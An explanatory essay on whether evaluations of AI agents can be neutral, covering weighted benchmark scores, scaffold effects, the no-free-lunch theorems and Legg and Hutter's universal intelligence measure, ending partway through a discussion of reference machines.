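# Can evaluations of AI agents be neutral across architectures and decision procedures?

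## What a neutral evaluation of agents would be

An evaluation of AI agents gives them a set of tasks and scores the results. Researchers use the scores to track progress, companies use them to decide which system to deploy, and public leaderboards use them to rank competing systems. The same ranking may include a single language model with a few tools and a team of models that pass messages to each other. The test's designers must choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and connect every agent to them through software. In a neutral evaluation, these decisions would not determine the ranking. How far that is possible depends on what "neutral" means, since the word covers several demands that are easy to confuse.

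### Agents, environments and scores

An agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and is scored on the results. Its policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns one dollar and a wrong guess earns nothing. Which policy is better depends on the coins. With fair coins, always guessing 1 wins half the rounds and always guessing 2 wins a quarter. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing 2 wins 81% of rounds and always guessing 1 wins only 18%.

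In their formal account, an agent is its policy, a function π that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. They leave open how the agent arrives at those probabilities, so it could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons. Two agents with the same policy therefore have the same expected reward in every environment, whatever goes on inside them.

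A test with more than one environment has to combine the results. The usual way is a weighted sum, which Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, define in general form:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_{\mu} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and $w_{\mu}$ is the nonnegative weight of that environment in the final score. Some weights are explicit, while others follow from the choice of tasks, since an environment that the designers leave out has a weight of zero. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling all the rewards in one environment has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight.

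Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under mild technical conditions, every score of this form equals an agent's expected reward in a single environment. The idea is to construct an environment that first draws one of the original environments at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then behaves like that one without revealing which it is. An agent's expected reward there is the weighted sum. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing an environment, so a broad average has no special status compared with a single task.

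Current benchmarks fit this scheme. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at the task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The task and grader together serve as the environment. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testers estimate the expected reward by averaging over several trials.

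### Architecture, scaffold and decision procedure

An agent's architecture is the way its parts fit together, including the model, the memory, the tools and any division into several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with other architectures, including a centralised team, in which one agent directs the rest and assembles their findings. All the architectures had the same prompts and tools, and their computing budgets were matched.

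The scaffold is the software around a model, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that supplies context, tools and memory and turns the model's output into actions. Many sources call it a "harness" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how people in the field blur the distinction between the two terms. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the scaffold and the model working together.

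A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns beliefs and preferences into a choice. Suppose an agent can take 40 points for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 points or nothing. An agent that picks the highest expected reward tosses the coin, which is worth 50 points on average. An agent that picks the option with the best worst case takes the 40. The two agents may agree about the coin and the value of points and still act differently.

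### Three agents in two environments

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another. Agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6, and agent C scores 0.4 and 0.2. Let $w$ be the weight of the first environment, so that the other has weight $1 - w$. The totals are then:

- A: $0.9w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.6w$
- B: $0.5w + 0.6(1 - w) = 0.6 - 0.1w$
- C: $0.4w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.2w$

A leads B only if $0.7w > 0.3$, so the first environment must have more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight.

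| Weight of the first environment | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.25 | B |
| 3/7 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.286 | A and B tie |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.35 | A |

C comes last in every row, and would under any other weights, because the other two agents score higher in both environments. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No choice of weights can then put the dominated agent ahead. If neither agent dominates the other, each does better in some environment, and a designer can put either one ahead by giving enough weight to an environment where it does better.

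Real architectures behave much like A and B. Kim and colleagues report that on Finance-Agent, a set of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, the single agent averaged 0.349 and the centralised team 0.631. On PlanCraft, which requires planning in the video game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 0.568 and the team 0.282. The researchers traced the difference to the structure of the work. Several agents can research a company's filings, news and operations in parallel, but crafting an object takes a short chain of steps, and dividing them among agents only adds messages. If a test combined only these two benchmarks, the single agent would lead by 0.002 at equal weights, and the team would lead if Finance-Agent had more than about 50.4% of the weight.

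Dominance supports a ranking only for the environments tested, and adding one environment can end that dominance. In the same experiments, the centralised team beat a team of independent agents, which did not communicate with each other, on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the independent team scored 0.350 and the centralised team 0.278. That comparison used only 20 tasks, so chance may have contributed to the result.

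Dominance also leaves many pairs unranked. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) proposes leaderboards that allow ties. Every system that no other system dominates shares first place, and the procedure then repeats for the rest. In the paper's invented example of nine systems and two scores, five systems share first place. In the example above, A and B would share first place and C would come second. As a test adds environments, dominance tends to become rarer and more systems tend to share first place.

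### What "neutral" can demand

One could require that all environments count equally, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one environment. Suppose the designers of the test above add a near-copy of the second environment. If all three count equally, the first environment has a third of the total weight, which is less than 3/7, and B overtakes A by 0.57 to 0.50. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes weights that would resist this effect and notes that designers typically choose weights arbitrarily.

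The problem also occurs in real evaluations. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed a public leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 language models. Two of the six, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the plain average counted nearly the same thing twice. When there are infinitely many environments, equal weighting is impossible because no uniform distribution over them exists. Legg and Hutter conclude that "we must weight some environments higher than others." Even where every problem can be weighted equally, doing so can make all search methods tie.

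A neutral evaluation would also rank agents the same way under reasonable changes of conditions, such as the weights, the length of the test or the scaffold. If two agents trade places when only such conditions change, this is called a rank reversal. Legg and Hutter describe an example in which only the length changes. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other earns 0.2 on average for 80 cycles while it explores, and 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer draws level at cycle 640 and stays ahead afterwards.

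The ranking depends on which weightings count as "reasonable". If all of them do, one agent ranks above another only when it dominates it, but people often agree enough to rule some weightings out. For example, if everyone accepts that the first environment deserves at least half the weight, A beats B under every remaining weighting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes this idea. Each model has a result for each criterion, and the benchmark specifies a family of weightings that users may apply to those results.

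Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random weightings of their six benchmarks to test how much a real ranking depends on the weights. The top model changed in 38% of draws when all weightings were equally likely, with 23 different models reaching first place, and in 12% when the draws stayed close to equal weights. First place is the least stable part of such a ranking, however. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leader to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and the full rankings with and without MMLU-Pro agreed closely (a Kendall correlation of 0.946, where 1 means the same order).

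Neutrality can also mean that a test rewards agents for what they do and not for how they are built. The formal framework has this property because only actions affect rewards. In practice, whether a test has it depends on the grader. For an agent that books flights, Anthropic describes a check on whether the reservation exists in the database, which an agent can pass by any route to that result. Anthropic's sample test for a coding agent, however, includes a check that the agent called particular tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. An agent that made the same correct repair by other means would fail that check.

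A test can meet this last demand and still suit some architectures much better than others. The single agent beat the teams at PlanCraft because it completed more of the tasks, not because the scoring penalised teamwork itself. Meeting one demand also doesn't guarantee meeting another. In the example above, A leads B when the environments have equal weights, but moving a tenth of the total weight from the first environment to the second puts B ahead.

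The cases below test these demands in turn. The no-free-lunch theorems concern the equal weighting of problems, while the universal intelligence measure gives simpler environments more weight. Newcomb's problem raises the question of whether payoffs can depend on an agent's behaviour without favouring a decision procedure. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 show how much rankings change when the scaffold, weighting or question format changes.

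### Uniform shifts and agent-specific effects

Changing the conditions of a test nearly always changes the scores. Whether it changes the ranking depends on how the effect is spread over the agents. The score of agent $i$ under condition $c$ can be written as

$$S_{ic} = a_i + b_c + d_{ic}$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's general level, $b_c$ is a shift that the condition gives to everyone, and $d_{ic}$ is whatever the condition does to that agent in particular. When two agents face the same condition, $b_c$ cancels out of the difference between them. With equal weights A scores 0.60 and B 0.55. A clumsy scaffold that costs both of them 0.10 leaves A ahead by 0.50 to 0.45. A scaffold that adds 0.10 to B alone puts B ahead by 0.65 to 0.60. An agent-specific effect reverses a ranking only if it favours the agent behind and exceeds the gap.

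Both patterns appear in a small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which ran three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o) on the same 15 customer-service tasks under four scaffolds. All three models did worst under one scaffold, react, which resembles a uniform shift. Sonnet beat Haiku by one task under three of the scaffolds, but by three tasks under the fourth, which shows the model worked examples. That scaffold was one of Sonnet's two best and Haiku's second-worst. GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one scaffold, tied with Sonnet under another, and came last under react. With only 15 tasks, these differences are unreliable. Repeating one Sonnet run under identical settings changed its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

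*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) offers evidence that shifts are close to uniform. It uses data from the SWE-bench leaderboard, which ranks agents on repairs to real software. A statistical model with one number for each scaffold and one for each language model, but no term for specific pairings, explained 98.9% of the variation in scores across 20 scaffold–model pairings. But with ten scaffolds and seven language models, it had 16 free numbers to fit 20 results, so it could hardly have fit badly. The size of the shifts is more informative. The estimated effects of the scaffolds spanned 37.6 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the language models. A uniform shift is harmless only if every agent receives it, and on a leaderboard where entrants bring their own scaffolds, a weaker model with a better scaffold can rank above a stronger model.

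When models share a scaffold, its differing effects on them seem to overturn rankings mainly between close rivals. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that new scaffolds changed agents' scores but roughly preserved their order. It suggests that a scaffold can seldom lift a weak model past a much stronger one, and that scaffolds tuned to a particular model may be a minority, though its data cannot separate these explanations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, where adding a single search tool to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in models, but scaffold effects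 can easily be that large.

Whether an agent-specific effect is a flaw in the test depends on what the test is meant to compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models under several scaffolds if the aim is to judge the models themselves. A buyer choosing between finished products gets the scaffold as part of the product, so its effect belongs in the score.

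## The no-free-lunch theorems: weighting every problem equally

A test's designers could try to favour no agent by including every possible problem and counting each one equally. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that, for search problems, every method then gets the same average score. Wolpert and Macready called this a "no free lunch" theorem because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on the rest. People often cite the theorem as proof that no general-purpose method can exist.

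### The theorem and its proof

A search problem has a finite set of points X and an initially unknown function f that gives each point a value from a finite set Y. A search method queries one point at a time and uses the values observed so far to choose the next point. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where the points are mixtures of chemicals, the value is the patient's chance of recovery, and each query is an expensive experiment. In agent terms, the search method is the agent, its rule for choosing the next point is the policy, and the function is the environment.

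The theorem assumes that X and Y are finite, which holds for anything a digital computer can represent. It also assumes that the method never queries the same point twice. Many practical methods repeat queries, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct ones. Finally, the average gives equal weight to all $|Y|^{|X|}$ functions from X to Y. The score can be anything computed from the values found, such as the highest one, but it cannot include running time.

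Write $d_m^y$ for the list of values that a method finds in its first $m$ queries, in order. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any such list,

$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Each side adds up, over all functions, the probability that one of the methods finds that list. Any given list is therefore as common with one method as with the other, so any score computed from the list has the same average for both.

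The original proof, which *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) sketches, uses induction on the number of queries. Exactly $1/|Y|$ of all functions have a given value at the first point queried. That value may influence which point the method queries next, but that point is new, and every value is equally common there among the functions that match the values found so far. Each query therefore divides the number of matching functions by $|Y|$, so exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce any given list of $m$ values, whatever the method. The values already found give no information about the points not yet queried.

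### Three points and two queries

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. Each method queries two points, and its score is the best value it finds. One method queries points 1 and 2, and another queries points 2 and 3. A third, adaptive method queries point 1 first, then point 2 if it found a 1 or point 3 if it found a 0.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Points 1 and 2 | Points 2 and 3 | Adaptive |
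|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **3/4** | **3/4** |

Each method succeeds on six functions and fails on two. All of them fail when every value is 0, but the other function they fail on differs by method. Any other method that never repeats a query would also average 3/4, even one designed to do badly. For the same reason, hill climbing, which moves towards higher values, finds a maximum no sooner on average than hill descending, which moves towards lower ones. A method that queried point 1 twice would average 1/2.

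The tie also rules out dominance over the full set of functions, because a dominant method would have a higher average, so one non-repeating method can dominate another only on a restricted set of problems. Wolpert and Macready point out that two methods with equal averages can still perform differently on individual functions, with one winning narrowly on many and losing heavily on a few.

### Which sets of problems produce a tie

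All methods can also tie over a smaller set of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001, as Everitt and colleagues recount. If all functions in the set count equally, all methods tie on every possible score if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

The three functions with a single 1 form such a set, because moving the 1 to a different point gives one of the other two. Two queries find the 1 unless it is at the point left out, so every method scores 2/3 on average. If the function whose 1 is at point 3 is removed, querying points 1 and 2 always finds the 1 and scores 1, while querying points 2 and 3 finds it only if it is at point 2 and scores 1/2 on average.

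Closed sets are uncommon even in this small example. The eight functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set must include all or none of each group. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions, or about 6%, meet this condition.

Some unequal weightings also preserve the tie. Igel and Toussaint proved that all methods tie if and only if functions with the same values in a different order have the same weight. For example, doubling the weight of the function that is 0 everywhere preserves the tie because it lowers all averages equally. Doubling the weight of the function whose only 1 is at point 3 breaks it by helping methods that query point 3. Igel and Toussaint conclude in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that one cannot expect an arbitrary weighting to satisfy the condition.

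If a weighting fails the condition, methods must differ on some score, but not necessarily on the one the tester cares about. For example, a set might contain just two functions, where one is 1 everywhere and the other is 0 at point 3 and 1 elsewhere. Any two queries find a 1, so all methods tie on the best value found in two queries. But methods that start at different points can differ on the value of the first query, which averages 1 at point 1 and 1/2 at point 3.

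Such ties also depend on the problems being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that for functions of real numbers, they exist only in a few extreme cases.

### Agents that change their environment

In the search problems above, the function stays the same during the search. Wolpert and Macready also proved a version for functions that change over time, independently of the queries. An agent's actions usually do affect what happens next, and Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) extended the result to this case.

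Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of states and a table that gives, for every state and action, the next state, an observation and a reward. He included only machines that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. By his Proposition 2, every agent's expected score is then the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent's expected score is 0.5. The result holds however the designer divides the weight among machines of different sizes.

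For any two possible rewards, the proof pairs each machine that gives the first reward for a particular action in a particular state with a machine that gives the second and is otherwise identical. The two machines behave the same way until the agent takes that action in that state, so the agent is equally likely to reach that point in both. All rewards are therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent's policy.

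This argument needs the no-repeat condition, because an agent that returned to a state could use what it had learned there. Take a machine with one state and two actions, left and right, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. Over two steps, an agent that starts with left, repeats it after a 1 and switches after a 0 averages 5/8 per step across the four possible machines. An agent that always chooses left averages 1/2, and one that starts with left, switches after a 1 and repeats after a 0 averages 3/8. Now suppose that the second step takes place in a new state with its own table of rewards. The first reward then gives no information about the second, and all three agents average 1/2. The tie therefore requires both equal weighting and agents that cannot learn anything useful from experience.

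Hibbard defends the condition on physical grounds, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never returns to exactly the same state. People still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

### Patternless problems and the universal prior

The main reply to the theorems is that a uniform average consists mostly of problems with no pattern to find. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes this case for algorithms that learn from labelled examples and then label new ones. If all ways of assigning labels count equally, every algorithm does as badly as random guessing, so with two labels it is wrong half the time. This average counts errors only on examples outside the training data,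 a choice that Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares to forbidding repeated queries in search. Lattimore and Hutter object that the uniform average makes evidence worthless, since even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a numerical example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These three observations fit $19^{16}$ functions. Each of the 19 possible outputs for the input 0 occurs in exactly $19^{15}$ of them, including the output 0, which most people would guess.

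Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a pattern precise. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a reference machine, a universal computer chosen in advance. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s, which a few words can describe, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a description about a million bits long. Simple strings are rare because there are too few short programs to produce many of them. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. The same is true of functions with values 0 and 1, since such a function is a list of bits.

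The universal prior gives a function f a weight that falls with its complexity K(f):

$$m(f) = c \cdot 2^{-K(f)}$$

The constant $c$ makes the weights add up to 1. If the shortest program for one function is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 30, the first function gets $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as much weight. Choosing a program's bits by coin toss and running it on the reference machine gives approximately the same weights. Everitt and colleagues therefore see the prior as a natural choice if some unknown program generated the problem. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, which causes serious difficulties for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure.

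### The size of the free lunch

A free lunch exists if some method does better than another on average. Lattimore and Hutter proved that one exists for two-label problems when problems are weighted by the universal prior. They considered all strings of $n$ bits and let the algorithm see all but a fixed number of the labels. For large enough $n$, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2.

The algorithm in their proof hardly learns. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it predicts the same label for all the rest, choosing whichever is better on average. This gives it an advantage because the rule "every label is 1" has a short program and keeps at least a fixed share of the weight as $n$ grows. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

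They also studied an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the examples. It does well on structured problems, but only with suitable training data. Suppose the label of each four-bit string is its first bit. If the training examples are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent labelling gives every string a 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With randomly chosen examples, the algorithm would probably find the right rule.

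Everitt and colleagues proved that search has a free lunch whenever the set of points is large enough. Take functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. For some other positions, the program must get longer as the set grows, because it has to specify where the 1 is. These functions therefore have different weights even though they contain the same values in a different order. This violates Igel and Toussaint's condition, so search methods no longer all perform equally. They also differ in the average number of queries they need to find the maximum.

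The same functions limit the size of the advantage. Everitt and colleagues call them needle-in-a-haystack functions because nothing the method finds before the 1 indicates where it is. When every position is equally likely, any method needs $(|X|+1)/2$ queries on average, which is 2 for three points and about 500,000 for a million. Yet the functions are simple. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the position, while a typical function with values 0 and 1 needs about a million bits. The universal prior therefore gives the needle functions enough weight to put a floor under the average:

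$$\text{expected queries} \ge c' \cdot \frac{|X|+1}{2}$$

Here $c'$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of points or the method. A good method can beat random search by a constant factor, but the number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of points. This holds even for methods that no computer could carry out.

However, the floor may be very low. In a related bound for computable methods, the constant is of the order of $2^{-100}$ for a method whose description takes 100 bits. Both bounds allow large practical differences between methods. The results do show that simple problems can be hard, so favouring simplicity does not by itself make efficient search possible.

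### The 2026 dispute over simplicity

Neither experience nor evolution can produce successful prediction without some initial bias, so experience of past problems alone cannot replace the universal prior. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same theorem applies to it. They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures that give the right output survive. If all functions were equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on the fourth.

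They propose a bias towards short programs that can use all the information already available, such as the contents of the internet. Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which starts from the universal prior and updates it as data arrive. It shows that another predictor can do substantially better only if its program contains extra information about the data. For example, a program that already contained next year's stock prices would do better, but nobody today could write it. They consider this bias the only known answer to the no-free-lunch problem.

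In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) denies that the method is universal. His central argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor never learns. The sequence is built by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Solomonoff induction escapes this argument only because no computer can run it, and any usable approximation loses the guarantee of learning every sequence a computer can generate.

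Sterkenburg also argues that the guarantee comes from giving weight to every computable hypothesis, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. With a suitable choice of reference machine, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so the advice to approximate it does not rule out any computable predictor. He recommends asking which situations suit a learning method's assumptions.

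Research on neural networks leaves the question open. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that a standard technique for keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong prior for simple programs. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) says that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to success on new data. A network may well be biased toward simple functions, but that bias helps only if the problems it is given are simple in the same sense.

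Both sides accept that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but they disagree about whether an ideal that nobody can compute offers useful guidance. Whichever side is right, the theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues helps little in designing a test, because it compares predictors on whatever data arrive and does not determine how much each kind of problem should count.

### Benchmarks that cover only some problems

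A benchmark of software repairs is not meant to represent every possible problem, and we have no reason to expect its tasks to be closed under permutation. The theorems are therefore not grounds for expecting agents to tie on it, or for dismissing a difference in their scores as an artefact. Such tasks also violate Hibbard's no-repeat condition in practice, because an agent can run a failing test again, see the same error and learn from it.

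The theorems limit what can be inferred from a benchmark's ranking. In the example with three points, suppose a benchmark contains only the two functions whose single 1 is at point 1 or point 2. The method that queries points 1 and 2 scores 1 on this benchmark, and the method that queries points 2 and 3 scores 1/2. On the other six functions, the second method leads by 5/6 to 2/3. Wolpert and Macready accordingly warn against generalizing from a few sample problems. Expecting the benchmark's leader to stay ahead on new tasks requires assuming that those tasks resemble the ones in the benchmark, which the scores alone cannot establish. Predicting that the other method will lead elsewhere also requires an assumption, because the remaining six functions favour it only if they are weighted about equally.

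Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, prove a related result that does not require closure under permutation. They define a method's bias towards a target as its chance per query of hitting that target, minus the chance for random search. The biases sum to zero over all targets of a given size. For example, a method searching among three points that divides its queries evenly between points 1 and 2 has a bias of +1/6 towards each of them and −1/3 towards point 3. They also report an objection by McDermott that no-free-lunch results matter little in practice, because people tailor algorithms to particular kinds of problem. The objection applies to this result too, because the biases cancel only when all targets count equally, and a benchmark has particular targets.

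Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues more broadly that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning unless one specifies a distribution of tasks. He also proves that an agent's lowest expected score over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. The result is correct, but it includes weightings that put everything on a single task, which few people would accept as a test of general ability.

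Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weighting can stop a general agent from counting as general. His proof covers only shifts larger than the failure rate his definition allows. If the definition allows an agent to fail on 5% of tasks, the proof requires shifting more than 5% of the weight onto a task the agent fails.

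## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

If agents tie when every problem counts equally, a designer who wants to rank them has to give some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure scores an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate, using the universal prior to give simpler environments more weight. The designer doesn't have to pick the tasks, but still has to pick a reference machine, which determines which environments count as simple. Later results showed that this choice alone can put almost any agent at the top or the bottom.

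### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

This is a weighted sum of the kind described at the start, in which environment μ has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Each environment in the set E is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and a computer program must be able to calculate those probabilities. The outcomes can still be random, as with a fair coin, where the probabilities are easy to compute. Legg and Hutter left out all other environments because no computer could run them as tests and most have too little structure for an agent to learn.

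The value $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward. The total reward in any environment in E is at most 1, so no environment can dominate the sum through the scale of its rewards. This limit also removes the need to choose how much to discount later rewards. Researchers usually discount them by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without an adjustable number, so in their measure the timing of rewards is part of each environment.

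K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program on the reference machine, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since every agent does perfectly in one that has intricate rules but always gives the maximum reward.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way, even if it sometimes fails.

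Hibbard objected that the measure uses programs as questions rather than answers. A short answer may be better, but a longer program poses a harder question and arguably deserves more weight. He conceded that the weights must eventually shrink, because infinitely many environments share a finite total weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

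### From simple agents to AIXI

Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a series of agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A simple learner would score higher. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts randomly otherwise.

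This learner fails when the reward depends on its previous action, for example when it is rewarded only for alternating between up and down. A version that remembers the last two steps can learn to alternate. Both versions fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none and sliding down gives a large one. Climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much over two steps as resting twice, but only an agent that plans beyond the next reward will choose to climb.

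AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score on the measure. It starts by giving each environment a probability in proportion to $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the updated probabilities. As Alexander and colleagues' result implies, the measure's weighted sum equals the expected reward in one mixed environment, and AIXI is the best possible policy for that mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that some agents can still beat AIXI in individual environments. No program can compute K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, and practical versions have to be approximations.

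### The claim of objectivity and its exception

Legg and Hutter state that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that computation is a fundamental property and not the product of a particular culture, since all proposed models of computation have proved equally powerful. They also suggest that humans might not score especially well, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

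The measure also doesn't depend on an agent's architecture, because only the agent's actions affect its rewards. A huge table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed as well as a clever algorithm, and Legg and Hutter accept this consequence.

In the same list of properties, however, Legg and Hutter warn that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expect switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and think the ranking of their simple example agents is not very sensitive to which natural reference machine is chosen.

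### Why the machine matters less for prediction

Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first receives a translation program. If the translation takes $c$ bits, then

$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + c$$

for every object x, where U is the old machine and U' the new one. A translation in the other direction gives a similar limit. Changing the machine thus changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, and changes the weights by at most a constant factor. This is the invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter add that the constant is small for reasonable machines.

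The difference between two universal computers can also be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary universal computer would produce from random input with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a second computer that prints this string if its input is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest as the first computer would. The second computer is also universal, but it produces the string with a probability of at least 1/2. Translating from the first computer to the second takes one bit, but translating back takes about a million bits because the translation has to include the string.

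In prediction, even a large constant becomes negligible over enough predictions. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that a program can generate, the number of its mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. If the limit is one mistake per bit, a machine that makes the sequence 1,000 bits more complex raises the limit by 1,000 mistakes, which is 0.1% of a million predictions. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in this field treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly fixes one machine.

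A ranking of agents does not have this protection. Agent A from the first example leads agent B by 0.60 to 0.55 when the two environments have equal weights. If a new machine makes the first environment's shortest program one bit longer, that environment has half the weight of the other, and B leads by 0.57 to 0.50. More data cannot remove this effect, because the score is a fixed sum that includes the changed weights.

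### Hibbard's machine

Hibbard showed in 2008 that a designer could exploit this to give any chosen environment a weight of 1/2. His Proposition 1 constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, so the environment has a complexity of 1. To run on this machine, any other program must be preceded by a long row of zeros.

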